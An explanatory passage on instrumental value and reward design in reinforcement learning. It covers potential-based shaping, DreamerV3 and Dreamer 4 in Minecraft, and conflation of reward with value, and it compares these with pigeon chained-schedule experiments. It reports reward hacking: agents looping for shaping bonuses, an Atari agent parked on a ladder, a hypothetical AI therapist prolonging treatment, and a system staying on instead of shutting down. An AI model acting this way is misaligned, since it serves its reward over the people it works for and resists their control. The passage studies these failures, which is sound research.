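A learned value should usually be better for a task that the agent has completed many times under stable conditions. An explicit estimate is more useful for a new combination of familiar steps, or for a ten-year project that nobody will attempt 20 times. It is also better just after a known change, such as a step becoming impossible, because the agent can correct the estimate immediately.

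### When to revise the figure

A stored figure can go out of date when any later step in the chain changes. If step 15 becomes harder, every figure for steps 1 to 14 is too high. The agent can correct them all by working backwards, with only one multiplication per step, but first it has to notice the change. The coherence test won't detect it, because the old figures are still consistent with each other. The agent has to compare its predictions with what happens, so it needs a record of which assumptions each figure relies on.

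The figure also needs to change when everything goes well. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the project is worth 36 at the start and 60 after ten successes, because only ten chances to fail remain. If the agent still used 36 then, it might abandon the project for an alternative worth 50. Discovering a cheap bus to the distant town would also make the car less useful, even if the plan to drive there still worked perfectly.

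Recomputing everything after every piece of news would remove much of the benefit of storing the figures. The agent could instead work out how bad the news would have to be to change its decision. Suppose its best alternative is worth 20. If one step's chance of success falls from 95% to 90%, the project's value falls from 36 to 34, and the agent should carry on. The alternative would be better only if that chance fell below about 53%.

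But an agent that ignores every change too small to affect its decision can end up with a badly wrong value. If all 20 steps get slightly harder, one after another, each change lowers the value by only about 5%, but together they lower it from 36 to 12. The agent has to keep a running total of the changes since it last computed the value and recompute when the total is large enough to matter. It should also recompute when it misses a milestone, when there is a new way to reach the final goal, or when the goal's worth changes.

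## Paying reward for the subgoals themselves

A designer can reward the agent at each subgoal instead of waiting for value to travel back along the chain. Researchers call this reward shaping. But it can change which behaviour is best, as the savings bonus did when it made looping worth more than the job.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives a similar example without discounting. An agent moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move along the row towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so stepping forward and back earns 1 in total. Reaching the goal ends the task, so the agent always earns more by making another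 round trip first.

This has happened in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Giving a bonus and taking it back

The loop stops paying if a backward move costs the agent the 3 points it earned by moving forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

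$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra payments over an episode of *T* steps. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything between the first state and the last cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

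If the state that ends the task has a potential of 0, the agent's total reward changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever it does in between. This change is the same for every plan from the same starting state, so the best plan is still the best. The result also holds when actions have uncertain outcomes, and Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another kind of bonus without changing the best policy there, but can't rely on it in every environment.

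The savings example shows the difference. γ is again 0.9 and the job gives a reward of 10. The third column adds a plain bonus of 2 for savings. The fourth column uses a potential of 2 for having savings, 4 for owning the car and 0 otherwise. The last column uses the correct values (8.1, 9 and 10) as potentials.

| | Original reward | Plain bonus | Rough potential | Perfect potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
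| Save | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Buy the car | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Start the job | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Spend the first wages | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Waste the savings | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.71 |
| *Total for finishing the chain* | 8.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| *Total for saving and wasting for ever* | 0 | 10.5 | 0 | −8.1 |

Looping is better than finishing the chain only under the plain bonus. With either potential, finishing the chain beats looping by 8.1, as it did under the original reward.

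### A perfect potential

If the potential of each state is its optimal value, the correct move always gets a reward of 0, and a mistake immediately gets a penalty equal to all the reward the agent will lose later because of it. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would then choose correctly at every step. A long chain becomes a series of one-step choices, and the optimal value of every state under the new reward is 0. Klassen notes that this makes learning easy.

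Shaping doesn't widen the action gaps that make long chains difficult. It subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the differences between actions stay the same. In a chain of 1,000 steps with γ at 0.999, a wasted step still lowers the return by about 0.0004. But the critic now has to detect that difference next to a value of 0 instead of 0.37, and the loss appears on the step where the agent makes the mistake.

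The catch is that someone has to supply the potential, and a perfect one is a complete list of instrumental values. The TD rule makes this explicit. Suppose an agent learns a table V′ from shaped rewards. If we write U(s) = V′(s) + Φ(s), the update becomes

$$U(s) \leftarrow U(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,U(s') - U(s)\,]$$

This is the ordinary rule for the original reward. If V′ starts at 0, then U starts at Φ, so shaping has the same effect on a table as filling it in with Φ before training. A potential is therefore a set of stored instrumental estimates supplied by the designer. Unlike Skade's figures, it needs no separate place in memory, and ordinary learning corrects its mistakes, though at the usual pace, which can be very slow on a long chain.

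A rough potential can still help. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, with a cost of 1 per step. They used

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\,\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\;t$$

where *n* is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. If *t* is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. It takes no account of where the agent is between flags, but it gives the critic a rough idea of how much of the chain remains. They also tried a more finely tuned potential. Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

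### Twelve milestones in Minecraft

The best-known test of pursuing a long chain of subgoals is collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a video game set in a randomly generated world. The player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to mine stone and then iron, make a better pickaxe and dig for diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

DreamerV3 did this without human examples. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave the agent a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The agent also received a reward of −0.01 for each heart of health it lost and 0.01 for each one it recovered.

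DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, and none of the other algorithms in the comparison ever found one. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average score was 9.1, so it typically reached about nine of the 12 milestones in an episode.

Hafner and colleagues describe these rewards as sparse, and they are sparse compared with those in most video games. But having 12 of them makes a big difference to whether a value function can guide an agent through a chain. DreamerV3 used a discount factor (γ) of 0.997, which gives a reward of 1 that is 24,000 steps away a value of about 5 × 10⁻³², far too little to guide the agent. If 12 milestones were evenly spaced over the same distance, each would be 2,000 steps from the previous one, and a reward of 1 at that distance has a value of about 0.0025. The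 early items are much closer together than that.

The published experiments don't show what happens without the milestones. Hafner and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm, such as its method of scaling returns, and tested the effect on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on training the world model to reconstruct what the agent sees, and less on its predictions of reward and value. These tests don't measure how many rewards the agent needs, but the discount alone makes it very unlikely that the same agent could have learned from the diamond reward only.

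Still, the agent had to do some unrewarded work. Many recipes need several units of the same material, and only the first unit earned a reward. The agent learned to keep collecting anyway, so its critic must have given some value to the second and third units, since otherwise nothing would have trained its policy to gather them. This is implicit instrumental value, learned over the shorter stretches between rewards.

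Each item gave reward only once, so the agent couldn't earn more by dropping a log and picking it up again. The designers also showed the agent the largest quantity of each item it had held, so it could tell which milestones it had collected. But these rewards aren't potential-based, because the agent keeps them even if it never finds a diamond. Suppose a cautious policy always reaches the iron pickaxe and finds a diamond in 1% of episodes. A bolder policy dies after five milestones in half of its episodes, reaches the pickaxe in the other half, and finds a diamond in 5% of all episodes. The cautious policy scores about 11 on average and the bolder one about 8, so training favours the cautious policy even though it finds a fifth as many diamonds.

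### Dreamer 4 and a list of prompts

Dreamer 4, the 2025 successor, learned the task from recordings, without practising in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of video of paid players, recorded with their mouse and keyboard actions. They then taught the agent to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning on episodes generated by the world model.

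The designers divided the game into 20 tasks and marked in the recordings where a player had completed one. The agent takes the current task as an input and gets a reward only for completing that task. During a test, a fixed sequence of prompts switches it from one task to the next until it reaches diamonds.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
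| Controls | Keyboard and camera, with simplified crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Rewards | 12 milestones, once each per episode | 20 tasks, one at a time |
| Next subgoal chosen by | The agent | A fixed list |
| Longest episode | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The two diamond figures aren't comparable, because the controls and time limits differ. DreamerV3 could craft an item with one action, but Dreamer 4 had to move the mouse through the game's menus. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, also reached diamonds with a mouse and keyboard, but it needed 270,000 hours of web video and 194,000 hours of practice in the game.

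Over 1,000 test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. Only about one in 40 of the episodes with an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond. Reinforcement learning in imagination helped most with the later items. Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a model that handles text and images, to imitate the same players, and the resulting agent made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time.

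Dreamer 4's policy update may suit tasks with small action gaps because it uses only whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than the critic predicted, not by how much. A tiny advantage therefore counts as much as a large one, provided the critic gets its sign right.

Dreamer 4's critic doesn't have to encode wood's value for getting diamonds. While the prompt is for wood, wood is the goal, and the list links it to the later subgoals. The lower policy in HIQL worked the same way, except that another learned policy chose its waypoints. Dreamer 4 is thus good evidence that an agent can carry out a long chain if people divide it into subgoals and specify their order, but not that a learned value function can find the chain itself. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such subgoals automatically as future work.

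### Rewards for agents with limited time

If an agent had unlimited time, computing power and experience, its designer would do best to reward exactly what they want it to achieve. Real agents have limits, and one may achieve more of that goal if it learns from a different reward.

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg studied this in 2009 and 2010 by searching for reward functions as evolution might. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe this work as explaining that evolved reward functions often reward means as well as ends because agents then learn faster. Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why animals seem to want food and play for their own sake, although natural selection favors both only through their effect on reproduction. A reward for eating also gives a reason to eat to the agent that could otherwise learn only by starving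 that it needs food.

Rewarding subgoals can help an agent that has little time to learn, as the ten-state corridor shows. With a reward of 1 at the end and a step size of 0.1, a distraction worth 0.01 has a higher value than the first state until about the 45th walk. An agent that lives for only 30 walks would do badly if it followed those values. If each forward step also gives a reward of 0.1, the first state has a value of about 0.02 after two walks, and the agent prefers the corridor to the distraction. Judged by how often it reaches the end, this agent does better than the first, even though reaching the end is not all it is rewarded for. An agent with thousands of walks ahead of it would gain little from the extra reward, because it would learn to use the corridor either way.

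The benefit of rewarding subgoals depends on whether the agent can collect the bonus without doing what the bonus is meant to encourage. Rewarding forward steps is safe in a one-way corridor, but if the agent could turn round, the bonus would produce Klassen's loop.

### When a slight confusion does severe harm

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers not to use reward to tell an agent how to achieve a goal, because the agent might achieve the subgoals without achieving the goal. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small mistake of this kind can do more than a little damage.

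Suppose *r* is the reward that people actually care about and V\* is the optimal value function for it. A proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if it is a mixture of them:

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^{*}$$

The degree of conflation is β, a number greater than 0 and at most 1. Multiplying the proxy by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best.

The example has three states. In the common state, which has a reward of 0, the agent can try to move on to the instrumental goal, but each attempt succeeds with only a small probability ε. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1 per step. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M* and sends the agent back to the common state. People want the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always try to move on.

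With *M* at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, a full cycle takes about 1,002 steps and earns 999, or roughly 1 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step. But the instrumental goal has a high value because it is one move from the reward. Relative to the common state, its value is about 997 and the terminal goal's is about 999.

Now let β be 0.01, so that the proxy is 99% correct. Staying at the instrumental goal yields about 9 per step under the proxy, while completing the cycle still yields only about 1. The agent therefore stays, which is the worst thing it could do. With these numbers, any β above roughly 0.002 makes the agent stay. When *M* is 20 and the wait averages 15 steps, the threshold is about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the best policy for the proxy is the worst for people once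 *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. First, the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward. Second, it can often revisit some state that has a high value but a reward well below average. Minecraft's milestone rewards avoid the problem because the second property doesn't apply to them. The agent can hold a log for as long as it likes, but it gets the reward for a log only once. If every log gave a reward of 1, an agent could do better by cutting wood for the whole episode than by looking for diamonds.

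Conflation uses the same numbers as a perfect potential, yet a perfect potential does no harm. Conflation rewards the agent for being in a valuable state, and keeps rewarding it while it stays there. Shaping instead rewards the change in value between one state and the next, so the agent gets no extra reward for staying at the instrumental goal. Adding an instrumental value to the reward is safe only if it is subtracted again when the agent leaves that state.

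### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

Designers can cause conflation by adding bonuses, but it can also arise when an agent learns its reward from people. In a common method, researchers show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They then fit a reward function, assuming that people prefer the clip with more reward.

People also consider what a clip is likely to lead to. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. If neither of two clips reaches the treasure, most people would still choose the one in which the robot moves towards it. The method assumes that they would have no preference, so it can explain their choice only by assigning more reward to squares near the treasure.

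Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can equal V\* plus a constant. This happens with unlimited data when each clip shows a single step, both clips start in the same state, people choose according to the value of the state where each clip ends, and the comparisons link all the states. β is then 1, and more data won't help. In the three-state example with ε at 1/15, the agent then gets stuck if *M* is greater than about 1.08. Longer clips include more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

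The clearest case in a trained agent comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where Ibarz and others (2018) trained agents on rewards learned from people's feedback. To finish the level, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. One agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. In a video, the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, which suggests that the reward function had come to include the value of being near the key. Both conditions were present, because finishing the level would have ended the game and the reward with it, while the top of the ladder was always available.

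Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer. If the learned reward function gives the AI reward for each short success, curing the patient ends that reward, so the AI may keep setting one-minute exercises. In another of their examples, people want a system to shut down. If the system gets reward for steps towards shutting down, it can get more by staying on and repeating those steps.

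The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and they don't expect a real learned reward to be an exact mixture of *r* and V\*. The ladder shows that agents can get stuck this way, but one Atari game isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

One remedy is to change the model of how people choose. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed scoring each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learning the reward and the value as separate functions, a separation that an ordinary critic doesn't make. The value function can then account for people's preference for the robot to approach the treasure, so the reward can stay on the treasure itself. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause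 the problem.

Another remedy is to reward each action according to its quality. Under a perfect potential, the reward is the action's advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best available action, so the best action always gets 0. Marklund and colleagues note that Knox and others (2024) confirmed that this reward preserves the best policy. But when Knox and others used a learned approximation of the advantage as the reward, agents did poorly in a set of time-limited tasks. The approximation presumably gave some loops a small positive total reward, which could not happen with a perfect potential.

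### An overseer who judges each step

The looping agents all planned to collect the same payment again later. A designer can prevent this by training an agent to maximize only its next reward and having an overseer approve each step according to how useful the overseer expects it to be later. MONA, a training method from 2025, works this way. Byrnes describes approval as playing a similar role in human motivation.

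The three-state example shows why this can work even with a reward that would trap a far-sighted agent. Suppose the overseer rates every step by the value of the state it leads to. At the instrumental goal, staying is rated 997 and moving on is rated 999. An agent that looks only at the next rating moves on. A far-sighted agent with the same ratings also counts the long wait in the common state, where ratings are low, so it stays and collects 997 on every step. This is a mistake because the ratings already include the value of future states, and the far-sighted agent counts that value again.

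The agent no longer needs to learn values over a long horizon, but the overseer has to know them. In this example, an error of 0.3% in one rating could reverse the choice. The overseer may find it easier to compare the two steps directly than to rate each one separately, since both start from the same place. If a plan's first step looks useless to the overseer, the agent has no reason to take it, however well the plan would turn out. This protects against harmful plans that the overseer wouldn't understand, but it also rules out good ones.

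## How animals and people keep going through long chains

Pigeons can learn chains in which only the last step earns food. In a chained schedule, the bird works through several stages in a fixed order, each with its own signal, such as a coloured light. Finishing one stage turns on the signal for the next. A tandem schedule requires the same work for the same food but uses a single signal throughout, so comparing the two schedules isolates the effect of the signals.

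Kelleher and Fry (1962), in *Stimulus functions in chained fixed-interval schedules*, gave pigeons three fixed-interval stages in a row. In each stage, the first peck after a set time moved the bird on, and earlier pecks did nothing. When the signal was the same throughout, the birds pecked faster and faster until the food came. When each stage had a different signal, they paused for a long time in the first stage, pecked slowly in the second and sped up only in the third.

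In a fixed-interval stage, a pause delays the food only if it outlasts the interval, but when a stage requires a fixed number of responses, any pause delays the food. An experiment with three or five stages of the second kind found that signals still made animals wait longer before starting work again after a meal, except when the amount of work was smallest. The effect grew with the amount of work, and the pauses were longer with five stages than with three.

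Signals that show an animal how far it has come can hinder it, and an accurate value function explains how. Suppose the food is worth 1 and each stage of delay halves its value. With three different signals, TD learning gives the stages values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With one signal, a learner that relies on the signal can't tell the stages apart, so all three share a single value, *V*. The three training targets are 0.5*V*, 0.5*V* and 1, and their average equals *V* when *V* is 0.5. The first stage is then worth twice what it would be with its own signal, so the learner is less likely to prefer resting. An artificial agent could also become less willing to start a chain once it can tell how long the chain is.

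Distance from food can't fully explain how fast the animals responded. In chains of three to eight stages, response rates were generally lowest in the first one or two stages, however long the chain was. If distance alone set the rate, an eight-stage chain should have had many slow stages. In one seven-stage version, the first, third, fifth and last stages had the same colour, and responding sped up within every stage except the first two. The animals can't have relied on colour alone, because they treated the first and last stages differently. They may have used the time since they last ate. Sharing a colour with the last stage may also have given the third and fifth stages extra value, so a chain with eight different colours might produce a different result.

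An artificial agent that discounts future reward should also show the effect of distance from the reward. But it should not slow down after collecting a reward unless its designer builds in something like satiety.

### Working for the next signal

*A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement* (Kelleher and Gollub, 1962) analyses when the signals in a chain become conditioned reinforcers. A conditioned reinforcer is something an animal will work for because it has come to predict food or another basic reward. A dog that has often heard a click before being fed will learn to do things that produce only the click.

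Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, turned this idea into a model with two learning rules:

$$\Delta v = \alpha_v\,(u' + w' - v), \qquad \Delta w = \alpha_w\,(u' + w' - w)$$

Here *v* is the learned value of an action in the current state, and *w* is that state's conditioned value. The next state has an inborn value *u′*, which is positive for food and slightly negative for waiting, and a conditioned value *w′*. The numbers $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_w$ set the speed of learning. The model is closely related to TD learning, but it subtracts a small amount for each step instead of discounting.

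In this model too, animals can choose less reliably on early steps than on later ones. Suppose a chain needs ten correct actions in a row, any mistake sends the animal back to the start, and each unrewarded state carries a penalty of 0.2. A mistake on the first step wastes only that step, for a penalty of 0.2, while a mistake on the last step wastes all ten, for a penalty of 2. Enquist and colleagues assume that the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference between the actions' values. With the settings from one of their simulations and two actions to choose from, an animal that knew the values of a perfect run would choose correctly about 60% of the time on the first step and 98% of the time on the last.

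In that simulation, the animal could take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 5. It rarely waited at first, but when it happened to wait and collected the larger reward, the state in between gained conditioned value, and waiting gradually became the usual choice. Enquist and colleagues argue that this kind of learning, with help from inborn tendencies, may be enough to explain how most or all non-human animals come to behave efficiently. For example, a cheetah might be born inclined to wait when it sees prey, which would make it more likely to discover the benefit of waiting.

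They also suggest a reason self-control varies between species. It correlates with absolute brain size but not with brain size relative to the body, and animals with larger brains tend to be bigger and live longer. Longer-lived animals have more time to learn long sequences, so they may not need a special ability for self-control. Artificial agents are also limited by how much practice long chains require, but they have nothing like a cheetah's inherited tendencies unless training or design provides it.

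Experiments support the idea that the next signal is rewarding. Catania, Yohalem and Silverman (1980), in *Contingency and Stimulus Change in Chained Schedules of Reinforcement*, compared a three-stage chain with a schedule in which pecking during the first two stages never earned anything. Pigeons pecked faster in the middle stage of the chain, where a peck could produce the next signal. The difference disappeared when all three stages had the same signal, so the birds weren't simply responding to food being closer.

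Royalty, Williams and Fantino (1987), in *Effects of delayed conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules*, found that pecking depends heavily on how soon the signal for the next stage follows the peck that earns it. Their chain had three stages, each completed by the first peck after a varying interval that averaged 33 seconds. They then added an unsignaled 3-second delay between that peck and the start of the next stage. When the delay came after the first stage, pecking in that stage fell by an average of 77%, while later stages showed no consistent change. A delay after the second stage reduced pecking in the second stage by 59%.

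Three seconds is only about 3% of the time the whole chain takes. Even if food lost half its value for every 33 seconds of delay, an extra 3 seconds would lower the value of the first stage by only about 6%. Pecking rate doesn't measure value directly, but such a large drop in pecking suggests that the birds needed the next signal to follow the peck almost immediately. With a delay, they may have been doing something else when the signal appeared, so the signal would have reinforced that behavior instead of the peck.

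An artificial agent that records every action and its result can avoid part of this problem. It will still have trouble if an action takes effect several steps later and nothing the agent observes shows that the effect is coming.

### Whether dividing a wait changes its value

If two routes lead to the same food after the same delay, an accurate discounted value function gives them the same value at the start, regardless of how they are divided into stages. Pigeons don't always treat such routes as equal. In an experiment described in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, Zentall and colleagues offered pigeons two 20-second chains. One had a 15-second signal followed by a 5-second signal, and the other had the same durations in reverse order. The birds preferred the chain that ended with the short signal by two to one. They also pecked most at that short signal, which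 suggests it was an especially strong conditioned reinforcer.

Suppose the value of food halves with every 10 seconds of delay. Both chains are then worth 0.25 when the bird chooses, so a critic that had learned the correct values would be indifferent between them. When the last signal appears, it is worth 0.71 if it lasts 5 seconds and 0.35 if it lasts 15. The birds' preference makes sense if the value of the last signal influenced their choice more than the total delay justified.

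Other choice experiments have produced conflicting results on whether dividing a wait into stages affects choice. Leung and Winton's *Preference for unsegmented interreinforcement intervals in concurrent chains* reports a preference for undivided waits, based on five pigeons. Another experiment found that neither the presence of signalled stages nor their relative lengths affected which route pigeons chose, whether or not the two routes had the same times between meals. The weakening of early stages is therefore better established in how animals work within a chain than in which chain they choose.

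Researchers also disagree about what drives responding in the early stages. *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant* (2013) compares the idea that responding depends on how close a signal is to food, relative to the other signals, with the idea that it depends on the conditioned value of whatever the response produces next. TD learning includes both, because the value of the next signal depends on its distance from food. The 3-second delay can separate them because it removes the immediate consequence of the peck while barely changing the distance to food. The result favours the immediate consequence, at least as an explanation of how fast pigeons peck.

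### Values stored and values worked out anew

None of these experiments shows whether an animal knows what it is working for. It might predict that the chain ends in food, or it might only have a stored value for the next signal. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities using outcome devaluation. An animal first learns to press a lever for a particular food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and returns the lever without delivering any food, so the animal can't learn during the test that the lever now leads to something it doesn't want. If it presses less anyway, it must have combined its knowledge of what the lever produces with the food's new value. If it presses as much as before, it is acting on a stored value, which psychologists call a habit.

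The result depends on how the animal was trained. According to *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, some researchers have proposed that habits are more likely when rewards are infrequent, because responses and rewards are then further apart in time. If so, the early steps of a long chain should be especially prone to become habits. But the paper argues that a response's overall correlation with reward does more to sustain it than closeness in time. Earlier studies found that after long training on two levers, animals remained sensitive to devaluation only if they had worked for more than one kind of outcome. One of the paper's experiments gave a different result, so the conditions that produce habits aren't settled.

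A change in the body's needs allows a more demanding test, because it can make something good that has always been bad. Suppose an animal has learned to avoid a signal that always comes before a squirt of much too salty water, and then becomes short of salt for the first time. If the animal relied on a stored value, it would keep avoiding the signal until it tasted the water again and found that it now liked it. To approach the signal straight away, it would have to connect the signal with salt and salt with its present need.

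Many artificial agents have nothing like salt hunger, but the same distinction applies whenever their reward changes. An agent with an ordinary critic has to relearn the signal's value, while one that uses the successor representation can revise it immediately.

Stored values and planning can also work together in a single decision. A person might plan a few steps ahead and use a stored value for everything beyond that, as a chess program does when its search stops. They would then notice a change only if it fell within the steps they had planned. If an employer withdraws a job, someone who is saving for it will stop at once only if their plan extends as far as the job. The same person could therefore respond to devaluation on a short chain and ignore it on a long one. Artificial agents that look ahead have the same limitation, so this prediction doesn't depend on anything specific to the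 brain.

### Whether reaching a subgoal is rewarding

Once a value function has learned a chain, reaching an expected subgoal produces no TD error, because the rise in value from one state to the next only offsets the discount. If people still respond to the subgoal as they would to a reward, the brain must be doing more than updating a single value for the final goal.

A fair test would change the time to the subgoal without changing the time to the final goal. For example, the buyer might learn that the car will arrive a month early but the job will still start on the same date. If the car has no other use, the value of the whole plan stays the same. Someone who gets a separate reward for reaching subgoals should still be pleased, because the subgoal is now closer.

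Marking a subgoal can make pigeons respond more in an early stage of a chain, though the type of marker matters. Malagodi, DeWeese and Johnston (1973), in *Second-order schedules*, used two stages of 2 minutes each, with food only after the second. Pigeons responded little in the first stage of an ordinary chain. When the experimenters added a brief signal that had been paired with food, responding sped up as the first stage went on. The ordinary chain already marked the end of that stage by changing to the next signal, so a marker linked directly to food increased responding more than one linked to further work. Because the brief signal's value came from food, this experiment can't show whether an animal or a person would find an arbitrary new goal rewarding.

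People also don't automatically work for a signalled subgoal. In *Chained and tandem scheduling with children*, Long (1963) had children aged 4 to 7 work for trinkets and pennies. Chains that began with a stage requiring the children to respond slowly or hold back from responding nearly always produced the intended pattern of behaviour. Chains that began with a fixed interval rarely did so without extra measures, such as requiring more responses in the second stage. The children's behaviour therefore depended on what each stage required, not only on whether a signal marked its end.

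### Approval as payment for the early steps

According to Byrnes, people persist because others approve of the early steps, or because they imagine that others would. The pigeon results make one part of this plausible. If a 3-second delay can remove most of the pecking from a stage, then a person saving for years should find it much easier with some immediate consequence, which a friend's admiration could provide.

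But immediate consequences other than approval could also explain the results. A bank balance that rises every month is one, and it could gain conditioned value from the times money has led to something good. Pigeons keep working through short chains for signals that have nothing to do with approval. Approval is more useful as an explanation when ordinary conditioned value isn't enough, such as in a project unlike anything the person has finished before, because people can admire someone for starting a project that nobody has completed.

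The account is difficult to test if imagined approval counts. It seems to predict that people will give up more easily on steps that nobody they respect would admire. But if someone persists in secret, a supporter of the account can say that the person is imagining how others would react. A better test would measure how much people want a particular person's approval, change their opinion of that person, and see whether they lose interest in the work that person used to praise. People motivated only by the final outcome should carry on as before.

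Approval is also the explanation that depends most on human biology. If Byrnes is right that admiration is an inborn social reward, people don't have to learn that it feels good. An artificial agent has no such reward unless its designer adds one, for example through bonuses for subgoals or an overseer who rates each step. Human persistence is therefore weak evidence that an agent rewarded only at the end would persist too.

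### Strategies that harden into values

A rival explanation, from discussions of AI alignment, is that people stop needing a reason for the early steps. On this view, people start with a few early values and develop strategies to serve them. They gradually come to pursue these strategies for their own sake, and the strategies then lead to further ones. One comparison is with a company's staff. The company can dismiss those who stop being useful, but some become hard to remove and begin to influence its goals.

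If this is right, a person doesn't need to keep the final goal in mind or store a value for how useful the subgoal is, because the subgoal has become a goal in itself. But the person may keep pursuing it after it stops serving the final goal.

One objection is that many people do a job for years and never come to love it. Others love an activity the first time they try it, before it has been useful for anything. Some instrumental goals also continue to depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will probably stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, whereas someone who likes the taste has no such reason to stop.

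These examples show that hardening isn't universal, but Byrnes's model of valence as a weighted sum suggests one condition under which it may happen. Suppose the effort of a shift at work is worth −4 and the pay is worth 10, so the whole shift is worth 6. If a person has only ever experienced effort and pay together, the two concepts are always active together, so TD learning changes their weights by equal amounts. If both weights start at 0, each ends up at 3. The person then has a positive value for the work itself and would carry on for a while without pay. But if they have also worked unpaid hours and taken paid holidays, only weights of −4 and 10 fit all their experience, so they would stop working as soon as the pay stopped.

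On this account, a learner comes to value a strategy for its own sake when experience never separates the strategy from its reward. That would explain why people don't usually come to love their jobs, since most people have experienced both effort without pay and money without effort. The account also applies to artificial agents, because the argument depends only on the learning rule. An agent that has always reached the reward through a particular subgoal has no evidence about which of the two matters.

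A value that seems to have become terminal may only be slow to fade. In the ten-state corridor with a step size of 0.1, the first state still had a value of 0.41 a hundred walks after the reward disappeared. An observer who stopped watching after 50 walks might conclude that the agent had come to value the corridor for its own sake. A terminal value would have to persist long after the agent had learned that the state no longer led to reward.

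Supporters of the hardening view reply that creating a subgoal always gives it some independent influence, just as a company can't hire people without letting them affect its culture. Critics point out that agents can often compute what to do directly from the final goal, at least in small problems, and ask why larger plans should be different. Larger plans require more computation, which partly answers the question but only shows that an agent needs to store something. It could store cached values, which save the same computation, and discard them when the final goal changes.

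An old value can also survive without a number attached to it. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the example of Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer sees anything wrong with mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal. Her former values remain in how she divides up her options, and they still affect what she does.

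A subgoal could persist in the same way. Someone who spent years saving might still sort every purchase into "necessary" and "wasteful" after the reason for saving has gone, and so never consider some of the things they could now enjoy. Correcting the stored value of savings wouldn't change this, because the sorting happens before the person compares values. Aronowitz says her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents, because it depends on limits to computation, but artificial agents have such limits too. If an agent learns its own description of states, that description may still favour distinctions that were useful for an earlier goal, even after its critic has learned the values for a new one.

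## Language-model agents and long tasks

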